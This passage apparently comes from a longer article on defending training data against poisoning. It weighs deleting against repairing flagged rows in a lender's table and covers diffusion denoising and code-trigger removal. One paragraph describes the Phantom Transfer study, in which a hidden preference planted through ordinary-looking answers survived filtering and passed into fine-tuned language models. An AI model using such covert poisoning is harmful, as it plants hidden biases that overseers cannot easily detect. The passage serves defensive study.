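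Mendata doesn't recover the original image and doesn't need to, because a ship is still recognisable after small changes to thousands of pixels. But in a table, a program that changes a borrower's income by a few thousand makes the entry wrong. Huang and colleagues limit their method to images and assume that the attacker can't change the labels.

### Rewriting everything

A defender can also skip detection and rewrite every example. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add random noise to each training image and then remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A noisy version of image *x* is

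*x_t* = √α_t · *x* + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where a smaller α_t means more noise. The noise drowns the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model then reconstructs a plausible picture without them.

In one test, mild noise cut an attack's success rate from 100% without a defence to 4%, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Slightly more noise stopped the attack completely. The heaviest noise gave no further protection and lowered accuracy to 79.2%. Across seven attacks, the defence reduced success rates to between 0% and 16%.

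Hong and colleagues can also guarantee some predictions by training many models, each on a freshly noised copy of the data, and combining their votes. The guarantee holds only for changes below a certain total size. Invisible changes to images meet this condition, but an attacker who edits a table doesn't have to keep the changes small. To mask a false increase of 20,000, the lender would need to add so much noise that every other income became nearly useless.

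Rewriting has been less successful with text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to keep its answers short, then had it answer thousands of ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that referred to the target, but other models fine-tuned on the rest still picked up the preference. The defences they tried included filtering and rewriting the data. A filter model that knew exactly how the attack worked caught at most 6% of the answers, although all of them came from the biased model.

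Paraphrasing every answer usually weakened the attack more than this filter did. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the trained GPT-4.1 Mini named him as its favourite in 78% of cases after random deletion of a tenth of the data, 68% after filtering and 24% after paraphrasing. With the United Kingdom as the target, however, the figure was higher after paraphrasing (52%) than after random deletion (36%). Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to examine the trained model.

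Similarly diffuse attacks are possible on tables. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together without changing the distribution of either one. In the lender's table, an attacker could swap incomes between borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid. The income column would still contain the same numbers, so any outlier check on that column alone would flag the same values as before.

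The proposed remedy for associative poisoning repairs the data. The defender measures the association between every pair of features, flags the extreme pairs, and changes the data until those features are independent. This would suit the lender poorly, because low income may really predict default. The swap weakens that association, and enforcing independence would remove the rest. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* acknowledges that a defender needs outside information or strong assumptions about which associations are legitimate.

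### Where each response works best

Removal does little harm when rows are plentiful and the detector is precise. *SCR* (2026), a study of a filter for images with backdoors, compared a model trained after filtering with one trained on the complete clean dataset. The filtered model's average accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the clean model's on every dataset, and the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of images from each class at random, the backdoor still worked roughly 60% of the time or more.

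Deleting the same share of rows matters more in a small table. Losing 875 of 10,000 rows increases the random error of an average by about 5%. Losing the same share of a 200-row table also increases it by about 5%, but the error is already seven times as large. A lender with so few records has more reason to risk some wrong repairs rather than delete rows.

Repair can be worthwhile even in a large table if some groups are rare. The 10,000-row example contains only 1,500 defaults, and removal deletes almost half of them if the attacker has targeted that group. But a corrector may also work badly for rare groups, because it has few similar rows to learn from. It may give a self-employed borrower the income of a typical employee, which keeps the row in the table but erases what made it informative.

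Repair is a better option when columns are strongly related, because the corrector can work out the true value from the other columns, as in the payroll table with pay per year, month and week. If no other column determines the income, the lender can delete the row. If its model accepts missing values, the lender can instead blank the income and keep the other 19 cells.

Rows that an attacker has added have to be removed rather than repaired, because they have no true values to restore. An attacker who knows the filter used to remove them may still get some past it.

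False labels are easy to correct once the lender has identified them, at least when there are only two possible outcomes. Flipping a label is then a mistake only if the flag was wrong, and the effect of a mistake depends on which way the attacker flipped the labels. Suppose the attacker has recorded 1,000 of the 1,500 defaulters as having repaid, and the detector again flags 700 of these labels and 175 true ones. Removing the flagged rows leaves 500 recorded defaults in 9,125 rows, or 5.5%. Flipping the flagged labels gives 1,375 recorded defaults in 10,000 rows, or 13.8%, which is much closer to the true 15%, although 175 of those defaults are false.

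If the attacker has instead recorded 1,000 good borrowers as defaulters, repair mainly recovers repaid loans, which the table already has plenty of. It also mislabels 175 real defaults as repaid loans. Removal is probably better here.

A backdoor can combine a false label with a trigger, and a repair then has to undo both. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, look for triggers in code used to train models. They train a simple language model on a few clean snippets, then look for tokens whose deletion makes the code more predictable to that model. They add up the effect across all the samples because a single snippet gives too many false alarms.

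The program deletes every sample that contains the trigger, because deleting only the trigger would leave the attacker's label on the rest of the snippet. In 20 test scenarios, it found all the poisoned samples but also deleted an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 samples were poisoned, it would delete about 820 clean samples.

### A mixed policy

The lender could repair a flagged cell when the corrector's confidence is high and delete the row when it is low. Teng suggests combining methods, and the rule that all ten classifiers must agree is one way to measure confidence. Baran's classifiers could also measure it if they scored their chosen corrections.

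In the earlier example of 875 flagged cells, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the corrector has high confidence in its repairs to 400 of the 700 false cells, and 360 of those repairs are right. Only 60 of its repairs to the other 300 would have been right, so its overall success rate is still 60%. It also has high confidence in its repairs to 75 of the 175 clean cells, and may spoil them. The lender makes the 475 high-confidence repairs and deletes the 400 rows containing the other flagged cells.

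| Policy | Rows left | Attacker's values left | Wrong repairs | Clean cells spoiled, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 9,125 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | 10,000 | 300 | 280 | 175 |
| Mixed | 9,600 | 300 | 40 | 75 |
| Mixed, with a trusted copy of 8,000 rows | 9,920 | 60 | 8 | 15 |

If the false incomes all belong to the 1,500 defaulters, the mixed policy leaves the defaulters' average too high by 5,000 + 667ρ. Removal leaves it too high by 7,500, so the mixed policy is better whatever ρ is. Repairing everything is better still if ρ is below about a third, because it keeps more defaulters in the table and the 300 missed incomes therefore raise the average less.

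How confident the corrector should be depends on what a row is worth. Let *v* be the benefit of keeping a correctly repaired row and *h* the harm of keeping a wrongly repaired one. Repair is the better choice when the probability *p* that the correction is right satisfies

*p* > *h* / (*v* + *h*).

If a wrong value does three times as much harm (*h*) as a correct row does good (*v*), repair is better than removal only when the probability *p* that the repaired value is correct exceeds 75%. A lender could accept a lower probability for a rare group, where each row is worth more. In practice, the lender can only estimate *v* and *h*, for instance by training models on trial versions of the table and testing them on verified records.

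Doubtful rows don't have to be removed. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tests removing the most suspicious 10% of a large set of captioned images, but notes that it is hard to decide how many examples to remove. As an alternative, it suggests training on both the safe and risky parts with a method designed to withstand poisoning.

A trusted copy is more useful than any of these choices because it can also reveal the cells that the detector missed. In the last line of the table, the lender has an earlier copy of 8,000 rows that the attacker could not reach. It compares the two versions cell by cell and replaces every false value in those rows with the original, including about 240 of the 300 that the detector would have missed. The lender then applies the detector and the mixed policy to the remaining 2,000 rows.

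The comparison takes some care because legitimate updates also create differences. A borrower may have moved or changed jobs since the lender made the copy. The copy must also be older than the attack, which is hard to establish if somebody has been changing a few values a month. Any difference is suspicious in a field that should never change, such as the income stated on an old application.

An attacker who knows the policy can exploit either half of it. Confident repairs are vulnerable to the false local majorities that can mislead Baran, and deletion lets the attacker choose which rows disappear. For example, if the attacker wrote absurd telephone numbers into the records of 500 defaulters, a lender that deletes every flagged row would lose a third of its defaults, even though no incomes had been falsified. Repairing those rows would do much less damage, since a wrong telephone number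 hardly affects the model. Before deleting rows, the lender should therefore check whether the flags are concentrated in one group and whether the flagged column matters for the prediction.
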